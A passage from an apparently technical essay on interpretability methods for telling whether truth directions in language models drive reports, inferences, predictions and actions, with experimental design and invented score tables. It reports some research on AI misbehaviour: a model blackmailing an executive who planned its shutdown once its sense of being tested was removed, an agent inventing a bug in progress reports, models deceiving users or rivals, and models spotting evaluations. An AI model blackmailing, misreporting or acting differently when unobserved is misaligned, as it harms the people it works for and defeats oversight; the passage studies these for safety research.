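Even so, the remainder had some effect when swapped alone. It might act on the output directly, or later layers might use it to restore the concept along the lens directions. Clamping can distinguish these possibilities. The experimenter runs the model without intervention and records the relevant lens coordinates at every layer and token. In a second run, they swap the remainder while holding those coordinates at their recorded values. Any effect that disappears must have passed through the lens directions.

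| What the researchers swapped | New item among top five reports | Two-step answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| The raw lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part that lens directions reproduce | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with lens directions clamped | 0% | 6% |

The two columns use different standards of success, so the table doesn't show whether reports or reasoning depend more on the lens directions. But in both columns, a small part of the representation produces most of the effect, and clamping that part removes nearly all of the remaining effect. This is good evidence that, in Claude, reports and this kind of reasoning draw on the same representation.

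Clamping holds the original concept in place. If the remainder points to France while the clamped coordinates still contain China, the model has conflicting information and may answer as if the concept were still China. The 6% therefore doesn't show how useful the remainder would be without that conflict.

An experimenter could use clamping in the same way to test rival truth directions. For example, they could flip one candidate direction in the warehouse agent while holding a known report-driving feature at the value it has without the flip. If the predicted weight still changes from 12 kg to 212 kg, the effect doesn't depend on that feature. If the weight stays at 12 kg, the candidate may still be the agent's belief about the crate, because the agent may convert that belief into a reportable form before it calculates.

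### Routine processing takes another route

Some tasks use the same information without depending on the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was clear from the text but never named. They then swapped the language for another one at the tokens of the question. These are the results for a passage in Spanish, with "Spanish" swapped for "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
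|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after someone inserts a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" was about equally active in all four tasks, but only the first two depended on it. A probe would have found the language each time, which shows that information can be decodable without the model using it.

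The researchers made the swap only at the question, so the model could still have used the undisturbed Spanish passage to continue the text. Another experiment avoided this problem by making the change at every token. The model read text with lines of a fixed width, and the researchers changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties. This changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when it was asked how long the lines were, and from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of that number. But when the model continued the text, it broke its lines at the same place as before, and the lens showed no numbers during that task.

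The model represented the line length in each case, but used the lens directions only when it had to report the number or do something unusual with it. A test that checked only whether line breaks depend on the direction for the number would have rejected that direction, although the model uses it to calculate in other tasks.

The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say, and gave the model fourteen tasks. It did about as well as before at judging sentiment and grammar, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a text, and answering multiple-choice questions. It fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia, two-step questions, decoding a simple cipher, and writing sonnets. Its performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less when it could write out its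 reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

It's hard to tell in advance which tasks are routine and which are deliberate. For example, answering trivia questions depended on the lens directions, but choosing among given answers did not. Labeling a statement TRUE or FALSE looks more like the tasks that didn't depend on these directions. A direction that changes such labels may therefore have little to do with the model's multi-step reasoning, even if reports and reasoning share a representation elsewhere.

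### The same direction at different points

A model can also use the same direction differently at different layers. In one experiment, a sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it from the early part of the workspace hardly affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. The model needs the early representation to exclude France from its answer in the second task.

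The echoing agent, which says "full" but predicts 12 kg, might still use the same pair of directions for both tasks, with "empty" active when it calculates and "full" active when it answers. Steele and colleagues similarly found that one set of directions carried both the real color and the color Anna believed it to be.

Exchanging "full" and "empty" everywhere would then change both the agent's report and the weight it calculates, while exchanging them only where the agent calculates should change only the weight. The direction doesn't belong to either task, so it is useful to ask which content is active along it during each one.

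In an honest agent, reports and reasoning can share a representation without harming the test, because the experimenter can't choose the wrong feature. If the agent says "empty" and predicts 12 kg because of a single representation of the crate, the feature that drives its report is also its world-model feature.

### Changing behavior through what a model would say

Shared representations can also connect reports to actions. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

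This experiment resembles a test of belief, since the model acts differently depending on whether it takes the situation to be real. Nanda points out a simpler possible explanation, that the intervention stopped the model from writing words like "test" and their absence changed its decision. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because without the intervention the model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. A better check would keep the written text the same with and without the intervention.

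In a training experiment, researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on what it should say in reply, not on its behavior in the tasks. They then gave it cases in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, and asked for a progress report. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07, compared with 0.25 before the training. Removing the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

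In a second set of cases, where the instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing such directions raised it only to 0.23. Some of the improvement must therefore depend on something other than these directions. But the experiment suggests that training a model's reports can change its behavior through representations that both depend on.

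### Concepts, suppositions and truth

None of these experiments flipped a truth direction. "Spider" and "France" are concepts, and a list of active concepts doesn't determine which statements the model takes to be true. If the lens shows "crate", "14", "15" and "empty", the empty crate could be 14 or 15. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens doesn't show how concepts are related to each other. It also misses concepts that no single token expresses.

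The closest thing to a truth value that the researchers found was the word "false". When they made a model begin its reply with a factual error, such as a wrong capital city, "false" and other words of disagreement became active just afterwards. Swapping "true" and "false" at that point would be an interesting experiment, but the result would be hard to interpret if only the model's verdict depends on them. The lens selects the "false" direction because it makes the model say "false", so the direction may represent the word rather than a judgment that the statement is false.

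The lens directions can also represent what a model imagines. When the researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python, the lens direction for "python" became much more active. A probe for real Python code, with its lens part removed, barely moved, although actual Python code moved it by several standard deviations. Other properties, such as verb tense and capitalization, showed much the same pattern. So the part of the activation that feeds reports and reasoning can represent a supposition while another part represents the actual text. A candidate truth direction that passes a reasoning test might therefore represent the supposition.

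*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that in open models the lens tends to find features that change slowly over the text and strongly affect the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the lens mixes words that are about to appear with a small number of lasting concepts, and proposes separating them by leaving out part of the average. This could help distinguish a belief about a crate from a plan to say "full", although a plan can also last for many tokens.

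The experiments also don't show that the model reasons with a human-simulation feature. Anyone who read the prompts would agree that spiders spin webs and that García Márquez wrote in Spanish, so the model's own view and an observer's view would give the same answers. Only a case where the observer is wrong, like the doctored camera, can distinguish the two. If the agent gets the crate's weight right in that case, its calculation can't be relying on the inspector's mistake, even if its reports and reasoning have other things in common.

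### When answers and probes disagree

Probes can detect truths that a model's answers get wrong, which may seem odd if reports and reasoning often share a representation. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied such disagreements in two early language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. GPT-J's accuracy depended on whether they asked it, used a linear probe, or took a weighted average of the two.

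| Questions | Asking GPT-J | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false factual claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Some researchers had compared disagreements between a probe and the model's answer to lying. Liu and colleagues used the label "deception" only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong. These were common only for the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. In most other disagreements, the probe or the model was unsure. The probe and the model also did well on different questions, so combining them helped. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to the probe and the model reaching their predictions in different ways.

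A model can also get about 50% accuracy on true-or-false claims by giving the same answer every time. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

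Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was visible in the model's output. The model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO" gives a margin, which alone had an AUROC of 0.89. If, for example, valid conclusions had a margin of about 10 and invalid ones about 8, the model would say "YES" to both because both are above zero, but a cutoff of 9 would separate them. Choosing a better cutoff raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing it four worked examples had much the same effect. In a version with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

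Villuri and colleagues therefore distinguish a badly placed cutoff from information that the output margin lacks. They found a modest amount of such missing information in a task that required following an ant's movements on a grid. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59. On long paths, neither did much better than chance, so the model probably hadn't computed the ant's position. Researchers should compare a probe with the margin before concluding that the probe has found a belief that isn't reflected in the model's answers.

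Probes may also follow the model's answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on the first turn of a conversation and applied it unchanged to later turns. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 open models and found that common probing methods don't give a reliable truth direction that works across settings. Sometimes the probes did worse than asking the model. The paper also found that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically, so pushing a false statement's representation away from "false" may not make the model treat it as true.

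One kind of disagreement between a probe and a model's own reports is still relevant to choosing among truth directions. *The Confidence Manifold* compares a simple probe with Qwen2-7B's own estimate of whether an answer is true. On three ordinary sets of questions and claims, both had an AUROC above 0.9. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the probe scored 0.93 and the model's estimate scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

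The probe's success on misconceptions doesn't show whether the model reasons from the truth or from the popular belief, because the probe learned from labels that someone else supplied. A prediction could help show which. A model may repeat the popular belief that the color red makes bulls angry and still predict that a bull will charge a blue cape just as readily. Its prediction would then depend on something that its answer leaves out. If flipping a direction changed the prediction about the blue cape but not the answer about red, that direction would be a good candidate for the model's own view.

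## How to build a test with several consumers

The bull example has two consumers, an answer about the color red and a prediction about a blue cape. To choose among truth directions this way, a researcher would need more consumers, a few hundred statements and a safeguard against chance results. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately. Ying and colleagues pushed along several truth directions but measured only answer probabilities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the directions from four probes, but only by their effect on the model's outputs. Okcu and colleagues measured actions, but pushed along directions for moves in a maze.

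### Candidates and statements

Suppose a researcher starts with three candidates:

- The **plain direction** is the difference of means between ordinary true and false sentences.
- The **mixed direction** comes from a probe trained to recognize true statements both in prompts that call for honest answers and in prompts that call for false ones.
- The **observer direction** separates what a misinformed character believes from what the character doesn't believe. The researcher includes it to find out whether the tasks can exclude a human-simulation feature.

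Each test prompt tells a short story. In one, an engineer writes that the engine of the six o'clock ferry has broken down and nobody can repair it before morning. Maria has seen only the printed timetable, so she believes the ferry will sail. The statement to flip is "The six o'clock ferry will sail tonight". Some prompts tell the model to answer Maria truthfully, and others to answer her falsely.

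Three things should vary independently across the stories: whether the statement is true, whether the character believes it, and whether the instructions call for a "yes". Each of the eight combinations should have about the same number of stories. If two of these properties always occur together, a direction for one can be mistaken for a direction for the other. Ying and colleagues had this problem with a set of statements in which the model had to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements went against the user's expectations. A probe trained to recognize the expected statements usually ranked ordinary false statements above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0.28.

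In the story, the boat has already made two crossings today, 85 ticket holders are waiting on the quay, and one of them, Tom, needs the model to make a booking for him. After the story, the model gets one of four tasks, each in a separate run.

| Consumer | Task | If the ferry won't sail | If it will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Tell Maria whether it will sail | "No" | "Yes" |
| Inference | Count the boat's crossings today | 2 | 3 |
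| Prediction | Predict what the automatic gate on the island will count at seven | 0 | 85 |
| Action | Make one booking for Tom | Hotel on the mainland | Taxi on the island |

The report row applies to prompts that ask for the truth and is reversed for the other prompts. If a push makes the model predict that the gate will count 40 people, the researcher records this as damage.

For the report, the prompt should assign code letters to "yes" and "no" and change them from story to story. If the letters never change, a researcher can't tell whether pushing along a direction favors a meaning or just the letter assigned to it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a direction using questions where A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", then gave the letters new meanings. On average, pushing towards "expected" still favored the old letter, C.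 With one reassignment, the push shifted the score between the old letters by 3.00 and the score between the actual meanings by −0.33. On another set of questions, about everyday morality, the push mostly followed the meaning.

Before any flipping, the researcher drops the stories where the model gets a task wrong, and those where rewriting the engineer's message to say that the engine works doesn't change the result. The researcher uses some of the remaining stories to choose a layer for each candidate, then fixes all settings and tests them on the rest. Raj (2026) followed this order in *How Far Can You Steer?* with seven behaviors in four models. The size of an effect on the selection data predicted its size on new data well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Side effects were less predictable. Among the settings chosen to lower scores on three general tests by at most one percentage point,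 only 37.5% both kept their effect and stayed within that limit on new data. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

The choice of layer can bias the comparison. Picking the layer where a push most affects the stated answer would favor a feature that drives the model's report, so the researcher should choose the layer using the other three consumers and run the same search for the random directions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took the five layers where a probe was most accurate and kept the one with the median effect, which is more conservative than keeping the one with the largest effect.

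### Flipping with equal strength

A comparison of three flips isn't fair if one of them is much stronger. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a useful scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the attribute it asserts. Let $a$ be the position of a statement's activation along some direction, and $a'$ the position of its partner's. A dose $\lambda$ moves the activation to

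$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

A dose of $+1$ leaves the activation unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint between the two statements, and $-1$ is a full flip. If a true statement is at 3 and its false partner is at $-1$, a dose of 0 moves the true statement to 1 and a dose of $-1$ moves it to $-1$. Setting the position to zero, a common way to "remove" a feature, would be a dose of $-0.5$ here, halfway between the midpoint and a full flip.

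The researcher can give every candidate a dose of $-1$. The flips then match in meaning but may differ in length, so each candidate needs its own set of random directions, with pushes of exactly the same length as the candidate's. Raj reports length as a fraction of the typical length of the activations at that layer, which makes pushes at different layers easier to compare. For example, a push of length 8 has a strength of 0.08 where activations typically have length 100.

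Pushes of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore adjusts each push until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. It measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, and uses a target range of 0.09 to 0.11. A change in a two-way choice from 50:50 to 70:30 has a divergence of about 0.09.

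The result of a comparison with random directions depends on how those directions are made. Luo and colleagues tested a direction against sycophancy in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it changed the measured score by 4.23. None of 320 completely random directions changed it as much. They also built 320 directions from the original pairs of examples after reversing some of the pairs at random. Four of these had a larger effect than the tested direction, but all four pointed in a similar direction to it, with a cosine above 0.80 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

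Random directions are easy to beat as a baseline, because in a space of thousands of dimensions they are nearly at right angles to everything of interest. Directions from scrambled labels are harder to beat, but some of them largely contain the feature under test. It seems best to use both and report the cosines. The researcher needs many directions of each kind. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the outcome by 6.58 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for a real effect.

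### The score matrix

The score for candidate $d$ and consumer $k$ is the rate of content-appropriate changes minus the average rate for random directions:

$$S_{d,k} = p_{d,k} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} p_{r,k}$$

Here $p_{d,k}$ is the share of stories where flipping $d$ produces a content-appropriate change. The score subtracts the average of the same share over $m$ random directions. If flipping $d$ changes the inference correctly in 120 of 200 stories and pushes along random directions do so in 4% on average, the score is $0.60 - 0.04 = 0.56$.

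The following numbers are invented. The researcher has 200 stories and 50 random directions. For simplicity, the three flips have the same length. Random pushes produce the right change in 10% of reports, 4% of inferences, 2% of predictions and 6% of actions. The table gives each score with its 95% margin of error.

| Candidate | Report | Inference | Prediction | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain direction | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
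| Mixed direction | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 0.56 ± 0.07 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.34 ± 0.07 |
| Observer direction | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |

The margins are 1.96 times the standard error, which is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{s^2}{m}}$$

where $n$ is the number of stories and $s$ is how much the rate varies among the random directions, 0.05 in this example. The formula ignores the fact that candidates and random directions share the same stories. A bootstrap handles that better. The researcher draws 200 stories at random, with repeats, keeps all the results for each story together, recalculates the matrix, and does this 10,000 times to see how much the scores vary.

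The decision rule should exist before the results do. One reasonable rule is to choose a candidate only if it meets two conditions for the inference, the prediction and the action alike:

1. Its score is above 0.10 even at the bottom of its margin.
2. Its lead over every other candidate is above zero even at the bottom of the margin for that lead.

The mixed direction meets both conditions. Its smallest lead is over the observer direction on actions, $0.34 - 0.16 = 0.18$, with a margin of 0.09. The usual test, based on the model's answer, would have favored the plain direction, 0.80 to 0.60. The rule leaves out the report score because both a world-model feature and a report-driving feature can score well on it.

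Averaging the three other scores would be simpler, but it could let a candidate win on predictions alone. The stricter rule will more often select no candidate, which seems acceptable because the researcher can add more stories.

The observer direction's 0.16 on actions may arise because, in some stories, the model makes the booking through Maria, who would refuse to pay for a hotel if she expected the ferry to sail. The researcher should rewrite those stories and test again on new ones.

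### How many trusted labels the choice needs

A trusted label is a truth value that the researcher can be sure of. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates of change, $p_1$ and $p_2$, a researcher needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

labeled stories. The mixed and plain directions differ so much on predictions (0.52 and 0.08 before subtracting the baseline) that 14 stories would do. Telling the mixed direction from the observer direction on actions, with rates of 0.40 and 0.22, takes about 100. With rates of 0.30 and 0.25, it would take about 1,250. The closest comparison determines the total, and because the rule requires every comparison to succeed, 200 stories is more sensible than 100.

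This is far more than the one to three bits Burns expected to need. Choosing among three candidates takes only about 1.6 bits, but each flip is a noisy test, and many stories don't distinguish the candidates. The researcher can save labels by choosing stories on which the candidates' predicted effects differ most. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) studies this strategy with eight possible causal models and reports that it identified the right one in fewer rounds than choosing tests at random. The advantage depends on having tests that split the possible models evenly. If the tests are perfect, three even splits are enough to identify one of eight models, while tests that each rule out only one model could take seven.

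Invented stories are easy to label because the researcher decides whether the engine works. But although Maria is misinformed, anyone who reads the whole prompt knows that the ferry won't sail. The stories can therefore rule out a feature that represents Maria's beliefs, but not one that represents a careful reader's beliefs. The latter is the human-simulation feature that matters most in the SmartVault.

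To rule that out, some labels have to come from cases where careful readers were wrong and someone later found out. A chemist might have a model read the notes for an experiment and predict the result, record what several experts expect, and then run the experiment. The useful cases are those where the experts agree but are wrong, and the model is right. Collecting 100 such labels would be a serious project.

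### Controls

The score only partly rules out general damage, because a push can produce some of the right changes while also making the model worse at everything. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, a push that affected answers about characters' beliefs also lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.900 to 0.634 on simple questions about locations that didn't involve anyone's beliefs. The test should therefore include questions unrelated to the flipped statement, such as what color the ferry is.

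#### Holding the report-driving part fixed

If the mixed direction overlaps with a feature that drives the model's reports, that overlap might change the other results. To check, the researcher can repeat the flips while holding the report-driving part at its undisturbed value. Gao and colleagues have a practical way to find such a part. They calculate which small change in the activation just before the model answers would most favor one answer letter over another. They do this for many prompts and keep the few directions that account for most of these changes. The part of their steering direction that lay along those few directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but accounted for 96.3% of its effect on the letters.

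If the mixed direction's prediction score falls only from 0.50 to 0.46 under the clamp, its effect on predictions hardly depends on the report-driving part. A fall to 0.05 would be ambiguous, because the model may put a belief into reportable form before using it.

#### Pathways the model doesn't use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates that a push can also succeed through a pathway that is inactive in normal use. Suppose, for example, that the first of two numbers in an activation is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, but no later layer uses it. The second number would change the model's answer if it were not 0, but it is always 0 on ordinary text. The diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ separates true from false because of the first number. If we move a false statement, $(-1, 0)$, along the diagonal until it is as far along as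 a true one, it ends up at $(0, 1)$. The second number is no longer 0, so the answer changes.

Replacing the whole activation with that of a true statement would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the answer unchanged. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this whole-state patching doesn't disturb the inactive part. So for each story, the researcher should also patch in the whole activation from a version in which the ferry sails. If this doesn't change the gate prediction but pushing along a candidate direction does, the push has probably created a dependence that the model doesn't normally have.

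#### Keeping the statement out of the text

The model should give each result immediately, or after reasoning text that is the same with and without the flip, so that it can't rely on its own report. The story should give evidence for the statement without stating it, so that the model can't copy the answer from the prompt.

Jayabahu tried both versions of this in the game with the secret bit. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B. When the model instead had to compute the bit from the number of items in two queues and a rule for comparing them, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect by about layer 24. A push at layer 10 would have come before the model had computed a bit to flip.

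Indirect evidence can make a fact harder for a direction to read, though. Directions that Jayabahu fitted to stated bits sometimes ranked inferred bits backwards, with an AUROC as low as 0.282. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. The researcher should first check that each candidate direction can still read the fact at the point where they will push.

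#### Necessity and sufficiency

A flip tests whether changing a feature is enough to change a result, while removing the feature tests whether the result depends on it. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) use similar working definitions in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*: a set of features is sufficient if activating it improves the model's reasoning, necessary if suppressing it makes the reasoning worse, and specific if random features don't have the same effect. Activating features from successful English reasoning raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on mathematics problems in Vietnamese from 48.2% to 51.8%, but activating random features raised it to 52.3%, so the improvement wasn't specific to the chosen features. In Korean, activating the chosen features helped, while activating random ones did harm.

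The two tests can also give different results. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examines a direction that carries common-sense information about cause and effect. Removing it reduced an internal measure of how differently the model treated paired prompts by 96.3%, while removing a random direction barely changed the measure. Pushing along the direction alone didn't flip the model's yes-or-no answers, but copying over the whole activation from a matched question flipped many of them. So the internal difference between paired prompts depends on the direction, but changing the answer also depends on something else.

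In the ferry test, removing the candidate means setting its dose to 0. If the model depends on the candidate, it should then spread its probability over gate counts of 0 and 85 people. If it instead puts most of its probability on 30, the removal has damaged something else.

#### Nobody to fool

If the model can gain by misleading a person, its outputs may depend on what that person would believe. Some tasks should therefore have no audience. The automatic gate is a good example, because the model can't persuade it and loses points for a wrong count.

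This control is weaker than it looks, because the model may suspect that a researcher is reading. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) asked four Google models whether prompts looked like ones they would meet in deployment. Three of the four judged most of the prompts from a well-known honesty test much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the test prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Asking the same two questions about the ferry stories would be an easy way to check for this suspicion.

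### What a null result can mean

Even if the mixed direction had scored close to zero on predictions, earlier work on editing facts suggests some caution before concluding that the model doesn't use the direction.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared two ways of studying 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To find where the model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle, they scrambled the name in the prompt, which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Then they restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much the probability recovered. They also edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer. One would expect this edit to work best at the layers where restoring the activations had helped most.

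The restoration results did not predict how well the edits worked. At layer 6, where researchers usually made these edits, the correlation between the two was slightly negative ($-0.13$). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%. Average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

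They edited weights rather than activations, but their finding probably applies to activations too. The place where a probe reads truth most accurately may not be the best place to intervene, so a failed intervention there is only weak evidence against the candidate direction.

A success can be equally uninformative if the edit has been optimized. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) revisited a method that makes a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen by probes. With the original, simple pushes, those 16 worked much better than random heads. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well, and a single head was enough in five of 24 cases. The pushes in a flipping test should therefore come straight from the data, because a push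 trained to produce the desired result would probably succeed whatever the candidate represents.

#### Redundant copies

The model may store the same information along several directions, such as the five that Ying and colleagues found. If a later layer averages five copies, each at $+1$ for a true statement, flipping one lowers the average only to 0.6, and the researcher would have to flip three to make it negative. So if single flips fail, the next step is to flip several candidates together and compare the effect with that of flipping equally many random directions.

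#### Later compensation

Later layers may also undo what the push changed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same in many later layers of different models, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad and colleagues have a simpler explanation for much of this. In their view, nothing in the model reacts to the damage. Some neurons always work against the main signal, so when an experimenter weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too. They studied true-or-false verdicts in four models and found that a later neuron's contribution to the verdict follows a straight line:

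$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose given to the main signal, "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on that signal, and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. For example, if own is $1$ and $\gamma$ is $-3$, the neuron contributes $-2$ in an undisturbed run and $+4$ after a full flip, so after the flip it supports the original verdict. Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 clearly depended on the main signal in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights.

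Counting only changed answers can hide a strong dependence. In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron accounted for 52.7% of the difference between the model's verdicts on true and false statements. Fully flipping that neuron reduced the difference from 7.78 to 3.67, but the correct verdict was still ahead on average, so the neuron might have seemed unimportant by that count.

The researcher should therefore also record probabilities, and try doses of 0.5, 0 and $-0.5$ as well as $-1$. If the probability of the right new result rises steadily across these doses, this suggests that the model uses the feature, but that the push is too weak or something counteracts it. Much stronger doses are harder to interpret because they take the activations outside their normal range.

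#### The wrong place

A push may come too early, too late or at the wrong token. Copying over the whole activation is again the best check. If that doesn't change the gate prediction, the researcher has chosen the wrong place, and the result isn't evidence for or against the candidate. If copying changes the prediction but the push doesn't, the place is right and the candidate is missing something the prediction depends on.

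Jayabahu got a null result from a model that certainly uses the information. The trained Gemma model lied to the rival every time, which it can do only if it uses the secret bit. Yet pushing along the mixed direction made it answer truthfully at most 2 times in 1,000, even when the push was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. When a prompt told a model without this training to deceive rivals, the direction fitted to honest conversations changed its answers more than the mixed direction did, even though it tracked the truth less well. Jayabahu notes that neither result separates use of the bit from a general preference for one answer, because every trial got the same push. In the ferry test, the researcher avoids this problem by pushing true statements towards false and false ones towards true.

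#### A task that can't respond

Steering can fail even when nothing is wrong with the push or where it is applied. *ChainSearch* (2026) reports that a probe can tell from a model's activations whether its arithmetic reasoning is correct, but that steering towards "correct" doesn't consistently improve the reasoning. The paper suggests that linear directions may be the wrong tool. Another possibility is that the model does represent whether its reasoning is correct, but steering makes it more confident in a wrong calculation without leading it to fix the mistake. The ferry tasks avoid this problem because the story contains everything the model needs to work out the new result.

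Finally, a null result means little unless the same setup can produce a positive one. Luo and colleagues steered two models from English into French to show that their strict test could be passed. For the ferry stories, the researcher could steer the model along a direction for the number of ticket holders and check that the predicted gate count changes accordingly.

### Checking the test when nobody knows what the model believes

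Even when the test produces a clear winner, it may have chosen wrongly. We could check by running it on a model whose beliefs are known, but Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that such models are hard to find. They discuss this problem for deception detectors, which need examples of a model saying what it doesn't believe, and it also arises for truth directions.

Role-play can make it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In a prompt from the honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with lines such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing a story. Its false assurance to the president might not count as a lie, in which case a researcher who labeled it as one would be checking the test against an incorrect label.

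A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, it would be wrong to label "I am Qwen" as something Gemini knows to be false after that prompt.

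Implanting false facts in a model doesn't remove the difficulty, because researchers still have to find out whether the model believes them, using the same methods they would use for any other belief.

Smith and colleagues trace these problems to the familiar difficulty that one can infer a belief from an action only if one knows the goal. With a language model, both the belief and the goal are uncertain. In conversation alone, the model's only actions are further statements, so there is no other behavior to check its statements against. They suggest studying agents, and beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. For example, researchers have trained models to believe that the user is a man or a woman but never say so, and this belief still affects the models' behavior.

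That is an argument for using several consumers, but it doesn't validate the test. If the researcher judges the model's beliefs by its predictions and actions, and then chooses the direction they depend on, that direction will tend to agree with the researcher's judgments. Some partial checks are less circular.

One option is to try the test on a small network for which the right answer is nearly certain. The Othello models had no observer, but someone could train a similar network on games with comments from a spectator who sees a faulty copy of the board. The network would need the real board to predict legal moves and the faulty one to predict the comments. A test that chose the faulty board would have failed. Language models are much messier, so passing would be necessary but hardly sufficient.

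The researcher can also leave out one consumer, for example by choosing a candidate using only inferences and predictions, then checking whether flipping it also changes actions as it should. In the invented matrix, the mixed direction does best whichever consumer is left out. This check fits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, which Smith and colleagues adopt, that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict what the system does. On that view, a direction that predicts the effects of flips on new tasks would be a good candidate for the model's belief, even if nobody could confirm it any other way.

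On the same view, the question may not always have an exact answer. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just somewhere in the house. Similarly, two candidates could differ only on statements that don't affect anything the model does, and adding more consumers would never separate them.
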